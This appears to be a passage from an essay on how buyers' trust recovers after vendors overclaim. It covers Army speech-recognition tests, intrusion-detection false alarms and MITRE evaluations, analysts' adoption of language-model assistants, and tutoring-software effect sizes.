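| Recogniser | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Verbex 1800 | 0.2% |
| Nippon Electric DP-100 | 0.7% |
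| Threshold Technology T-500 | 1.4% |
| Interstate Electronics VRM | 2.9% |
| Heuristics 7000 | 5.9% |
| Centigram MIKE 4725 | 7.1% |
| Scott Instruments VET/1 | 12.6% |

The best machine made one error in about 500 words, and the worst made one in eight. Verbex was the new name of Dialog Systems, so in this case the seller's high figure held up on a similar task. A buyer who had read only advertisements could not have known which high figures were accurate. The testers had an interest of their own, since Texas Instruments was developing speech products, but the comparison included none of its machines.

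Five years later the US Army commissioned another test. In *An Evaluation of Speech Recognition Technology*, Joost, Moody and Rodman (1986) wrote that manufacturers had claimed high performance almost since the first commercial recognisers of the early 1970s, but that users often did not achieve it. They said this had led to a "perhaps healthy" scepticism about such claims. They also found "disappointingly few" large applications from which a buyer could learn.

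Joost and colleagues asked vendors for their literature and listed whether anyone had tested each product. AT&T had no independent tests available for its Conversant 1 system, and its entry on noise reads "no specific testing but meant for telephone lines". Several vendors advertised recognition of continuous speech, meaning ordinary fluent talk, but their products required speakers to pronounce each word carefully, so Joost and colleagues moved those products to a lesser category.

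They then tested nine recognisers with live speakers. Two men and two women trained each machine as its manufacturer recommended and then said 16 words, ten times each, in random order. The words were the ten digits and six commands such as "up" and "left". Each speaker did this in a quiet classroom, with recorded noise from a fast-food counter, and with recorded noise from a vehicle repair shop. Each machine thus heard 1,920 words. The table gives the share that it recognised correctly:

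| Recogniser | Quiet | Fast-food counter | Repair shop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITT (prototype) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Votan | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Intel | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Texas Instruments | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| IBM | 97.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Interstate CSRB | 96.1% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| Kurzweil | 98.1% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% |
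| Verbex 4000 | 91.6% | 69.7% | 63.1% | 74.8% |
| Interstate 4000 | 89.4% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 69.2% |

In the quiet room, the differences between machines were small enough to be due to chance. A salesman could have honestly demonstrated the Kurzweil system in an office, with 98% accuracy, to a customer who would get 81% in a workshop. Price was also a poor guide to accuracy. The two weakest machines on this task cost more than $5,000 each, while the one from Texas Instruments cost $1,155. Joost and colleagues pointed out that the two weakest machines were built for connected speech, in which the user does not pause between words, so testing them on single words put them at a disadvantage.

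In the next task, connected speech, speakers gave tank crew commands of three to five words from a 37-word vocabulary, and the testers counted the sentences that each machine got completely right. The ITT prototype got at least 98% right in every noise condition. The Verbex 4000 got 85% right in quiet and 63% in repair-shop noise. The Votan machine, nearly perfect on single words, got 64% right in quiet and 53% in the repair shop. ITT's machine could use the first word of a command to narrow down the next, whereas Votan's had to consider all 37 words every time. The Texas Instruments machine could not store the speech of two of the four speakers, apparently because they talked slowly and it ran out of memory.

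ITT's result warrants some caution because its machine was not yet on sale and an ITT representative stayed to tune it to each speaker. There were also only four speakers, and results varied widely between them. In a third task, three speakers tried three machines, reading out part numbers within fixed sentences. One speaker had 93% of sentences recognised correctly, and another had 64%.

The overall judgement was that almost every machine could perform well with the right speaker and that the technology was ready for many uses in the field. But Joost and colleagues rejected the idea that any worker could use a recogniser after a few hours of orientation, and warned that this belief could ruin a project that might otherwise succeed. An overclaim in this market was often a figure that was true for a practised speaker in a quiet room but that buyers assumed was true everywhere.

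### How a shared test worked

Joost and colleagues also complained that there were no performance standards, so people would always quibble about whether a test was fair. A vendor with a poor result could blame the words, the room or the speakers. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out to deny researchers that excuse.

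Charles Wayne, the DARPA programme manager usually credited with restarting funding for speech recognition, built on work that others had begun. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that he did so in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, but the proceedings of a DARPA workshop suggest a more gradual start. In the foreword to *Speech Recognition*, Baumann (1986) names Commander Allen Sears as manager of a speech programme that already involved nine research groups in February 1986. At the workshop, Sears put David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards in charge of evaluating performance and collecting data. Pallett had published the year before on how to assess recognisers, and Joost and colleagues took their definitions of types of speech from him. The contractors discussed plans for common benchmark tests that autumn, and BBN reported results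 on 100 test sentences in March 1987.

Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, calls the method a "common task". In outline it worked like this:

1. DARPA chose a task, such as recognising spoken questions about a database of ships.
2. A contractor recorded many speakers, and every team received the same training recordings with correct transcripts.
3. The examiner kept other recordings back and later gave them to all the teams without transcripts.
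4. Each team ran its system on them and wrote out the results in an agreed format.
5. One scoring program compared every team's output with the correct transcripts, and the teams met to compare scores and explain their methods.

*Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* describes how the laboratory later distributed speech recordings on compact disc and prepared separate test sets for development and for evaluation.

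The agreed measure was word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with what the speaker said and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where one word replaces another, deletions (D), where a word is missing, and insertions (I), where the system adds a word. It divides the total by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

One command from the Army test, "Driver move tank out slower", has five words. If the machine returns "Driver move the tank out faster", it has inserted "the" and replaced "slower" with "faster", which is two errors in five words, or an error rate of 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if a machine inserts many words.

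An agreed measure stops sellers and researchers from choosing whichever figure looks best. In this example, four of the five spoken words came out correctly, so a seller who ignored insertions could report 80% accuracy. A tester who counted whole sentences would report 0%. If a machine refused to answer when the result was uncertain, a seller could also leave those refusals out of its score. In the Army test, some machines' default settings forced a guess and others allowed a refusal, which made their errors hard to compare.

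Held-out test data, which are test cases that a product's maker has not seen beforehand, prevent a less obvious kind of overclaim. A program that stored the answers to known recordings would score perfectly on them and fail on new ones. Honest researchers can also mislead themselves. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a recogniser, each of which truly gets 90% of sentences right, and tests them all on the same 100 sentences. If the versions' errors are unrelated, luck alone will raise the best score to about 95% on average. The team will choose that version and publish its score, but the version will still average 90% on new sentences.

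A Carnegie Mellon paper in Baumann's proceedings shows how easily this could happen. The team tested its program on new recordings, studied the errors, corrected the program and tested again. This is a sensible way to improve a recogniser, but once researchers have changed a program in response to a set of recordings, its score on them is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do elsewhere. A neutral examiner can supply recordings that no team has used to adjust its program, and has no reason to favour any team.

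### Why researchers objected and why the money continued

Many researchers disliked the arrangement. Liberman has recalled complaints that it was like being back in first grade, with someone telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. Engineers who shared Pierce's view objected that if speech recognition was impossible, measuring it would not make it work.

A better reason for concern was that word error rate treats every word as equally important. Joost and colleagues observed that a tank driver who hears "faster" instead of "slower" could be in serious trouble, while one who hears no speed at all can ask for it. Word error rate counts one error in each case, so a team that tries to lower the rate may neglect the errors that matter most to users.

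A shared competition can also push everyone towards the same method. Sears wanted the groups to adopt whatever worked, whoever had invented it, but Fred Jelinek of IBM, an invited reviewer at the workshop, warned that it would be hard to stop people rejecting each other's inventions. Adopting the winning method avoids duplicated effort, but an approach that needs ten years to mature will score poorly in annual tests and may lose its supporters.

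The tests were attractive to an agency that had felt misled before, because a programme manager could show superiors that the error rate had fallen since the previous year on material the researchers had not chosen. Church and Hestness make the stronger claim that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Church took part in this research, so the claim is informed, but it is hard to verify.

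The order of events suggests that shared tests did more to sustain funding than to restore it. DARPA was already paying for speech research before the common benchmarks of 1987. In 1983 it had launched a large computing programme that included speech among its goals, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Rivalry with Japan could have restored some funding even if researchers had not changed how they reported results.

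### How much of the delay came from distrust

Overclaiming is well documented in this case. Joost and colleagues reported that real use often fell short of manufacturers' claims, and Pierce accused researchers of overclaiming too, though with less evidence. Funders and customers also drew back. The case therefore at least partly meets the first two conditions for lasting damage.

The withdrawal of funding was less complete than some accounts suggest. Liberman says US funding for speech recognition all but vanished from 1975 to 1986, but ARPA's own project ran until 1976, and DARPA's next one was under way before the workshop of February 1986. Other funding continued in between. In *Speech Systems Research at Texas Instruments*, a paper for a NASA conference of the late 1970s, Doddington counted seven active speech programmes at the company, three of them paid for by the Rome Air Development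 Center, a US Air Force laboratory. The Army was also developing a word recognition system. Jelinek had managed a speech group at IBM since 1972, and Nippon Electric's machine came second in the 1981 comparison. The main loss was one agency's large programme of open research, which mattered more to universities than to companies.

Independent measurements later showed improvement. In Army helicopter tests that NASA (1990) published, newer recognisers were more accurate than models from 1984. But machines still performed far worse than people. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the two on six collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clearly read speech in quiet conditions. On casual telephone conversation, the word error rate was 43% for machines and about 4% for people. Commercial success was still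 limited to a few areas. Current performance was enough reason for a buyer in 1990 to refuse to dictate letters to a computer, even if they didn't remember earlier broken promises.

The evidence for the fourth condition is therefore weak. The delay had at least two causes besides distrust. Methods were poor for much of the 1970s. Stephen Moshier of Dialog Systems, a vendor, compared published results in a paper for the same NASA conference and admitted that there had been essentially no fundamental progress since about 1969 to 1972. He blamed too little data, programming mistakes and adherence to wrong theories.

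Computers were also too slow and had too little memory. Harpy could not keep up with a speaker in 1976, and ten years later some commercial machines still ran out of memory on a vocabulary of 37 words. Several groups at the 1986 DARPA workshop were writing software for parallel computers because ordinary ones were too slow.

IBM is the closest comparison case. Its researchers had a patient employer and did not depend on ARPA, so the agency's distrust could not have held them back much. They made steady progress with statistical methods. Yet fourteen years after Jelinek took over the group, the IBM product in the Army test was a board from another division with a 64-word vocabulary. If a well-funded company needed that long, restoring trust would probably not have been enough to bring good dictation software to market in 1980.

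Distrust may still have delayed progress. Money could fix one of the obstacles on Moshier's list, scarce data, and shared recordings were among the first things DARPA's new programme paid for. Had the agency paid for them in 1977, more laboratories might have tried statistical methods sooner. Such a delay would mean that funders had prevented an improvement rather than refused one, so it would not count as lingering distrust. The damage is similar to when people stop trying a product and so stop learning about it, except that here the product also stopped improving.

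Past overclaiming does not seem to have put customers off recognisers that clearly worked. Janet Baker (1987), of the vendor Dragon Systems, described factory workers who entered data by voice because their hands and eyes were busy. Inspectors at the textile maker Burlington Industries reported flaws in moving cloth using vocabularies of 38 and 24 words. At another installation, operators averaged 30% more throughput within six weeks than with the earlier manual methods. A seller naturally chooses its best examples, but these fit the Army's finding that small vocabularies and trained users gave good results.

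US research money stayed scarce for longer in machine translation than in speech recognition, but people began using machine translation well before the funding recovered. *can be aptly compared with challenges* argues that steady, measurable progress in speech recognition overcame ALPAC's verdict some twenty years later and persuaded DARPA to pay for statistical translation. The US Air Force, however, began using a commercial system, Systran, to translate Russian scientific texts in 1970, only four years after ALPAC reported. Its readers wanted only the gist of a document, and a rough translation was good enough for that.

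## Security detection software, 1998 to 2026: false alarms and wary analysts

Intrusion detection software, which watches computers and networks for signs of attack, is harder for users to judge than dictation software, whose mistakes they can see at once. Users notice mainly its false alarms, and have complained about them for more than 25 years. Over that time sellers have offered similar functions under a series of new names, so this market gives some idea of how buyers respond when a product with a poor record is sold under a new name.

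### Two ways to detect an attack

In signature matching, experts write descriptions of known attacks, called signatures, and the software raises an alarm when network activity fits one of them. Axelsson notes that the method has difficulty with unknown attacks and that its signatures need frequent updates. A broad signature catches more variants of an attack but also causes more false alarms.

Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for each user or computer and flags whatever is unusual, such as an accountant's login copying thousands of files at 3 a.m. It needs no description of an attack, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, as well as employees who abuse their legitimate access. But most unusual behaviour is innocent, and a patient attacker can gradually teach the software that hostile activity is normal.

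### Sellers' promises and Axelsson's requirement

Allen, Christie and colleagues (2000) reported in *State of the Practice of Intrusion Detection Technologies* that much of the sales literature of the time suggested that buyers who installed an intrusion detection system could stop worrying about undetected intrusions. The US Air Force sponsored the report, which was written partly to help buyers tell hype from reality. It found that commercial systems missed too many attacks and raised too many false alarms, and that buyers had no credible, comprehensive product tests. The systems were reliable for narrower jobs, such as watching an unpatched machine for attacks on a specific weakness.

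Allen and colleagues also doubted that performance much influenced purchases. Managers compared their own precautions with those of similar organisations, and wanted to be able to show that they had taken due care if a case ever came to court. Vendors made claims that appealed to these concerns. A buyer who wants proof of diligence gets it from the purchase itself, so a system that misses attacks may never disappoint that buyer, though it will still disappoint the staff who have to answer its alarms.

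Axelsson calculated how few false alarms a detection system must raise for security staff to keep taking it seriously. He imagined a site with a few dozen users and one security officer, where computers log 1,000,000 records a day. He assumed that an attack leaves traces in about ten records, so the software judges 100,000 events a day, and that two of those events are attacks. Nobody had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. To avoid reaching that point, a detector must wrongly flag fewer than one harmless event in 100,000, or about one a day at this site.

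He then compared this requirement with published test results. In the largest test, Lincoln Laboratory ran several signature-based systems on simulated network traffic for DARPA, and the best of them came close to the requirement. Every anomaly detector in his comparison raised false alarms at least ten times too often. For the weaker systems, he estimated that between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real.

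Buyers could not have used these results to choose a system, because the testers withheld the systems' names. Detection rates also fell sharply on attacks the systems' designers had not seen. Axelsson qualified his own conclusion, writing that proving such systems could never meet the requirement would take as much work as proving that they could.

He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more data while attacks would probably not increase at the same rate. If the imagined site logged ten times as many events but still had two attacks a day, a detector that only just met the old requirement would raise ten false alarms a day, and only one alarm in six would be real. Its maker would have to cut the false positive rate to a tenth just to keep the officer's daily number of false alarms the same. An analyst who complains that these products never improve could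 therefore be seeing as many false alarms as before from software that has become more accurate.

### Gartner's verdict and the vendors' reply

Large companies pay the research firm Gartner for advice on what technology to buy. On 11 June 2003 its analyst Richard Stiennon called intrusion detection systems "a market failure", and Gartner predicted that they would be obsolete by 2005. It gave four reasons: the systems raised false alarms and missed attacks, needed constant monitoring, required a taxing process for responding to incidents, and could not keep up with traffic faster than 600 megabits per second (Bekker 2003, *Gartner*). Gartner advised buyers to spend their money on good firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network, and expected firewalls to take over the detection of attacks.

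Vendors were furious at Gartner's complaints. Andre Yee, who ran NFR Security, a vendor, predicted that industry analysts would disappear by 2005 because of their own "excessive false positives". Yee and a Symantec manager both said in *IDS and Gartner* (Sterlicchi, 2004) that vendors were already working on the problems when Gartner complained.

Marty Roesch, who had written the popular free intrusion detection program Snort and founded Sourcefire to sell an extended version, gave a more useful answer. In eWeek's *Snort Author Stands by IDS* (2003), he accepted Gartner's points about the quality and quantity of the data but rejected its conclusion. He said many of the false positives were real attacks on machines they could not harm. For example, the Code Red worm infected Microsoft web servers, so an alarm about Code Red reaching a Linux server was accurate but useless. Sourcefire was building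 a product to identify the machines on a network, which would help staff dismiss such alarms.

Roesch had an obvious interest, but he also had sales figures showing that Sourcefire took in more revenue in the second quarter of 2003 than in all of 2002. One company's growth does not prove that the market was healthy, but it suggests that many buyers who complained about false alarms were still paying for the software.

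Gartner correctly predicted that intrusion detection would move into firewalls, but intrusion detection systems did not disappear as it had expected. Roesch also expected tools that block attacks to end up as an upgrade to firewalls. Cisco, which makes network equipment, bought Sourcefire in 2013 and built Snort into its firewalls. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners, 90% of whom said they used an intrusion detection system, long after such systems were supposed to be obsolete.

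### Whether a new name repairs lost trust

By 2003 vendors were promoting intrusion prevention systems, which block suspicious traffic as well as reporting it. Stiennon accused them of hype. Some vendors used the new category to distance themselves from the old one. Parveen Jain of Network Associates, which sold McAfee products, told Sterlicchi that the company could not afford "all those issues that have bogged down traditional IDS products". A new product category is perhaps the closest that an industry with a bad collective reputation can get to the fresh start that a firm in Tirole's model can attempt by replacing its workforce.

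Blocking was a real change in what the product did, so the new name was more than a disguise, but renaming alone did little to win trust. Symantec's manager said that large banks worried about blocking something by accident during "a million dollar second" of processing, and Roesch said nobody would bet the stability of their network on the new systems. Buyers were more cautious about prevention systems than about the detection systems they replaced, because a prevention system could do more damage when it was wrong.

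A better test would be a product that stayed the same while its name changed. Alex Pinto, a former security consultant, thought he was seeing many such products in 2014, when vendors were advertising big data, behavioural analysis and machine learning. Machine learning software works out patterns from examples, whereas an expert has to write a signature. Pinto told Dark Reading (2014) that "most of the claims I am seeing are rebranded old techniques", and that most of these tools used methods that had been on sale in exactly the same form for ten years. Some vendors also claimed to have solved mathematical problems that researchers still considered open.

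Pinto gave no count of products, so his "most" is an informed impression. He ran a research project on machine learning for security and had given a talk the year before to promote it. He feared that dishonest marketing would give the whole field a bad name, and he proposed that buyers ask vendors where the data behind the model came from, what the model assumed about the buyer's organisation, and how staff would handle the false positives that even the best models produce. He said that a vendor who could not answer either did not understand the product or was lying about it.

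### Products that all advertise machine learning

Buyers had become harder to impress by the time of *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, a study by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues of 18 security practitioners recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. One manager with 25 years' experience summed up the vendors' pitch and his reply: "Everybody's got AI. Tell me what else you have." We would expect this reaction when good and bad sellers all make the same claim, because buyers can't use it to distinguish between them.

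The manager had come to ignore the label, but the group had not rejected the technology. Fourteen of the 18 participants had used or designed machine learning tools, and ten combined them with rules written by experts. One researcher estimated that rules could handle over 90% of detection, leaving machine learning to find patterns that people cannot see. Several participants thought machine learning should never be used alone.

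Participants objected mainly to false positives. The same manager said that customers annoyed by a tool's false positives would "immediately throw it out" and try another product. Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because they expected a second tool to catch some of them. This fits the earlier point that users learn about false alarms before they learn about misses, although the participants also had a sound reason to tolerate misses.

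They also complained about the tools themselves. Machine learning alarms often came without an explanation, and the manager compared them to a car's "check engine" light. Another participant disliked seeing a threat reported with 72% confidence, because security staff want a definite answer. But traditional rules were not always clearer. When a complicated rule raised an alarm, staff sometimes had to ask the colleague who wrote it what it meant. Mink and colleagues did not try to generalise from such a small group, some of whom they knew personally. Still, the participants judged machine learning on its particular strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that they were not simply fed up with vendors.

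### What "99% false positives" means

Alahmadi and colleagues quote an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms at one security operations centre were false. Analysts at these centres investigate alarms for their own organisation or for paying customers. In the survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. But only six thought that current intrusion detection systems were inadequate, and seven disagreed.

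Interviews with 21 practitioners at seven centres, five of them in the UK, explained the apparent contradiction. The analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from what one of them called "benign triggers", where the software correctly detects something the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java because old programs need them, and a signature for vulnerable Java raises an alarm for each one. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

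Some signatures were bad. One customer sold a type of table whose name included the words "drop table", which is also a command attackers use to delete data from a database. Every sale set off an alarm. Staff could not turn the signature off, because it might catch a real attack.

Vendors can overclaim because they and their customers may mean different things by "false positive." A vendor who counts only mistaken matches can truthfully report a low rate for software whose alarms almost never require action. The customer pays for the analyst's time whether an alarm is a mistaken match or a correct one that needs no action. An honest vendor would have to state how many alarms a typical customer gets each day and how many of them lead to any action, but both figures depend heavily on the customer's network.

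Unlike the buyer in the hot stove example, these analysts cannot give up on the product. "We still have to look at them," said the analyst who gave the 99% figure. As long as their job requires them to check alarms, they will keep getting evidence about the software and should notice if it improves. But Alahmadi and colleagues warn that constant checking can exhaust analysts and eventually make them less responsive.

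### A public test and its perfect scores

An independent test repeated over many years would show whether the products have improved. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the best-known public evaluations since 2019. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' methods. Each year its staff choose one or more known hacking groups, imitate their attacks on a test network, and record how participating vendors' products respond. In 2024 they imitated North Korean hackers and two ransomware gangs, LockBit and CL0P.

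The evaluations cannot show long-term progress, because MITRE changes the attacks every year and tries to make them harder. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, made this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). A product that detects 90% of one year's attack and 80% of the next year's may have improved. The market therefore lacks early and later measurements on comparable material, which the third condition for lasting damage requires.

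MITRE (2025) also declines to rank vendors. It publishes detailed results and leaves customers to decide which product suits them. According to *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, many practitioners find the results hard to interpret. Vendors readily offer their own interpretations. Palo Alto Networks announced "100% technique-level detections" in two successive evaluations, meaning that its product had identified every method the testers used.

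Such a figure may be accurate for the attacks in the test, but it doesn't measure how the software handles other attacks or how often it raises false alarms. Software that flagged every event would also detect 100% of attacks. Allie Mellen of Forrester told SecurityWeek that vendors who claim 100% are probably publishing only their favorable results, using settings that no real customer would want, or treating the evaluation as a competition. Palo Alto Networks said it had achieved its result without configuration changes. Even so, a buyer could easily take 100% as a promise about future attacks, which the test does not support.

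MITRE has made perfect scores less meaningful by also measuring alert volume and false alarms. It began counting alerts in 2024. Forrester reports that in the 2025 round, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts in each detection scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. The difference was partly due to some products combining related alerts into one case. In a test from the same round where all the activity was harmless, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it.

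Three large vendors stayed out of the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations. Microsoft announced in June that it would not take part so that it could concentrate on its own security programme and new products (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*). SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons in September. According to Techzine, the number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025.

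Vendors could have had good reasons to leave. Clancy acknowledged that taking part is expensive, that his team may have made the 2025 test too hard, and that it had let a yearly planning forum with vendors lapse. He planned to revive the forum for 2026. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part in 2025, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity and not on better security. But a vendor that has advertised a perfect score has more to lose from a harder test. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Microsoft had used its results in marketing as recently as December 2024. The public statements do not show whether fear of a worse result affected any of the three decisions.

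### Language models in the security centre

Vendors now sell language models, the technology behind chatbots, as assistants for security analysts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that years of useless alarms had not simply made analysts unwilling to try these assistants. The study interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026.

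Most participants liked language models for writing reports and summarising information about new threats, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. Another had watched a model repeatedly flag the nightly backups as possible data theft, because it failed to identify large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night as routine.

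These objections concern present products, and participants often blamed their own organisations for the problems. About half said the models gave unreliable answers because security centres failed to supply them with the right information. Analysts using older tools complained most about false alarms, but these practitioners worried most that colleagues would trust a model too much and let a real attack through. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said one head of security. Many wanted the models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people, which would bring back some of the work the models are supposed to save.

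Many were still willing to adopt the tools because they expected competitors and attackers to use them. Uptake under such pressure is poor evidence of trust. Thurner and colleagues also accepted only practitioners who already had experience with language models, which excluded the people most likely to distrust new tools, those whom earlier products had put off entirely.

Two field studies followed analysts as they used such tools at work. In the first, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's security team for six months. The students worked with 18 people there and built tools for them, including one that wrote search queries for the company's security logs.

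The first version of the query tool relied mostly on examples from the vendor's website, and analysts pointed out that its queries were poor. The vendor's own AI query builder had the same weakness because it had little access to the company's data. The students then added a place to paste in logs, and the head of the centre told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. Analysts began to use the tool more often, and one thought it was better than the vendor's. A new recruit reported regularly using another tool, which helps find the cause of an incident.

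The early scepticism in this case was justified because the tool was weak, and the scepticism faded when the tool improved. However, Hahn and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison, and the analysts gave their opinions to the people they had built the tools with.

The second study has better records of what analysts did. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, offered an AI assistant to experienced analysts at a university's security centre. For each alarm, the assistant searched the relevant databases and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Analysts could use it or not, and remained responsible for what they filed. By the end of July 2026, six of them had used it on 108 cases:

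| What the analyst kept | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All or part of the draft text | 98 | 91% |
| The recommended action | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

At first, analysts ran only three cases through the assistant in more than four weeks. It reported its search results as text, which a language model can invent, so a careful analyst had to repeat the searches. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each web page it had consulted. The model could not produce images, so analysts could trust that a screenshot showed a real page. Over roughly the next nine weeks, analysts ran 105 cases and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them.

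The assistant's searches were no more accurate than before, but analysts could now check them at a glance. This suggests that much of the early reluctance came from the effort of checking, and that a seller can reduce it without arguing about the past. The evidence is limited because analysts had also had more time to get used to the assistant, and the researchers changed the layout of its reports during the same period. A screenshot also cannot show that the assistant looked in all the right places.

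Analysts had good reasons for overruling some of the verdicts. The assistant labeled 40 cases uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of connection that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew how common this was at their university, but the assistant lacked that information. In seven cases the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign", but Banstola and colleagues found only one of these to be a clear error by the assistant. Either verdict was reasonable in the other six.

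The two field studies share some researchers, and in both, analysts received free tools from people who had worked beside them for months. One participant in the company study had "never seen a project" in which outsiders built tools with the team in this way. The results show that security analysts will change their minds about a tool, but an ordinary vendor might find them harder to persuade.

### Why automatic blocking often stays off

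Distrust seems most likely to linger where users have switched a function off, because they no longer see how well it works. In 2013 thieves broke into the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million detection system from the vendor FireEye. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, the system raised an alarm about the malicious software. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

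Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, and that most security centres avoid automatic action because false alarms have eroded trust in the tools. Caution would make sense even with a good detector, though, so the reluctance may not come only from earlier failures. A detector that just met Axelsson's requirement would raise one false alarm a day at his imagined site. The officer there could dismiss it in a few minutes, but if the detector blocked activity automatically, it would interrupt something legitimate every day.

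The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about automatic action, arguing over how much harm a mistake would do. One analyst thought it too risky. Another saw little harm in locking an account by accident, because an administrator could unlock it the next day, and considered delay the greater danger. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to one kind of alarm, which is raised when the same account logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

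A security team can test whether its caution is out of date without risking an interruption. The software lets the traffic through but records what it would have blocked, and the team checks the record after a month. NFR Security planned something similar in 2004. Its prevention system would block only threats it recognised with high confidence and refer the rest to an analyst, and customers could adjust the threshold as they gained experience.

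## Educational technology, 2007 to 2026: promised learning gains and school buyers

Schools cannot easily tell from use alone whether learning software works, whereas security analysts learn about a detector's faults from its false alarms. Nearly all students know more at the end of a year than at the start, whatever they used, so someone has to compare students who used the software with similar students who did not. Learning software is therefore close to a credence good, and some of its promoters have gone as far as claiming that a computer can do the work of a personal tutor.

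### The two-sigma claim

Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, wrote in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma". A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Dividing by it lets researchers compare results from tests with different scales:

effect size = (average score with the product − average score without it) / standard deviation

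On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, an effect size of 2 would move an average student from 500 to 700, ahead of 98% of the others. Bloom knew that a tutor for every student was impractical, and he challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well.

In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), the policy researcher Paul von Hippel writes that a Carnegie Mellon researcher claimed in 2001 that computer tutors were "solving the two sigma problem". In 2023, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, promoted its AI tutor Khanmigo with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

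Von Hippel also went back to Bloom's evidence, which came almost entirely from small experiments by two of his doctoral students. After three weeks, the tutored students did score two standard deviations higher than students taught as a class. But the test covered only probability or map-making, topics the researchers chose because the students knew nothing about them. The tutored students also took extra quizzes, with corrections, and had about an hour more teaching a week. A third group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and finished 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the class-taught students, which leaves about 0.9 for the tutoring. Larger reviews found much smaller average effects of tutoring, with 0.33 standard deviations in one from 1982 and 0.37 in one from 2020. None of the 96 studies in the 2020 review found an effect of two standard deviations.

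Software did better against this lower standard. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) presented the results of VanLehn's 2011 review, which compared several kinds of tutoring with no tutoring. Answer-based software checks only a student's final answer, step-based software gives feedback on each step of the working, and substep-based software also discusses the reasoning behind a step.

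| Type of tutoring | Comparisons | Average effect size | Where an average student would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 165 | 0.31 | 62nd percentile |
| Step-based software | 28 | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
| Substep-based software | 26 | 0.40 | 66th percentile |
| Human tutor | 10 | 0.79 | 79th percentile |

These averages come from different experiments, so the near-tie between human tutors and step-based software is only approximate. In ten direct comparisons, the human tutors were ahead by 0.21 on average. Still, a seller who called step-based software nearly as good as a human tutor had some evidence in 2011. But a buyer who had heard of Bloom would expect an effect of 2, and the human tutors in these studies achieved only 0.79.

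The results also depend on the test. *Two-Sigma Tutoring* cites a finding that tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on broader standardised ones. Results for tutoring software vary in the same way. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reviewed 50 evaluations and reported a median effect of 0.66, but the gain depended heavily on whether the test was local or standardised. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* covered only school mathematics, mostly compared the software with ordinary lessons, and concluded that it had "perhaps a small positive effect". A seller can therefore quote a large and accurate figure that is a poor guide to gains on the state test by which a school is judged.

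### The federal trial of 2007

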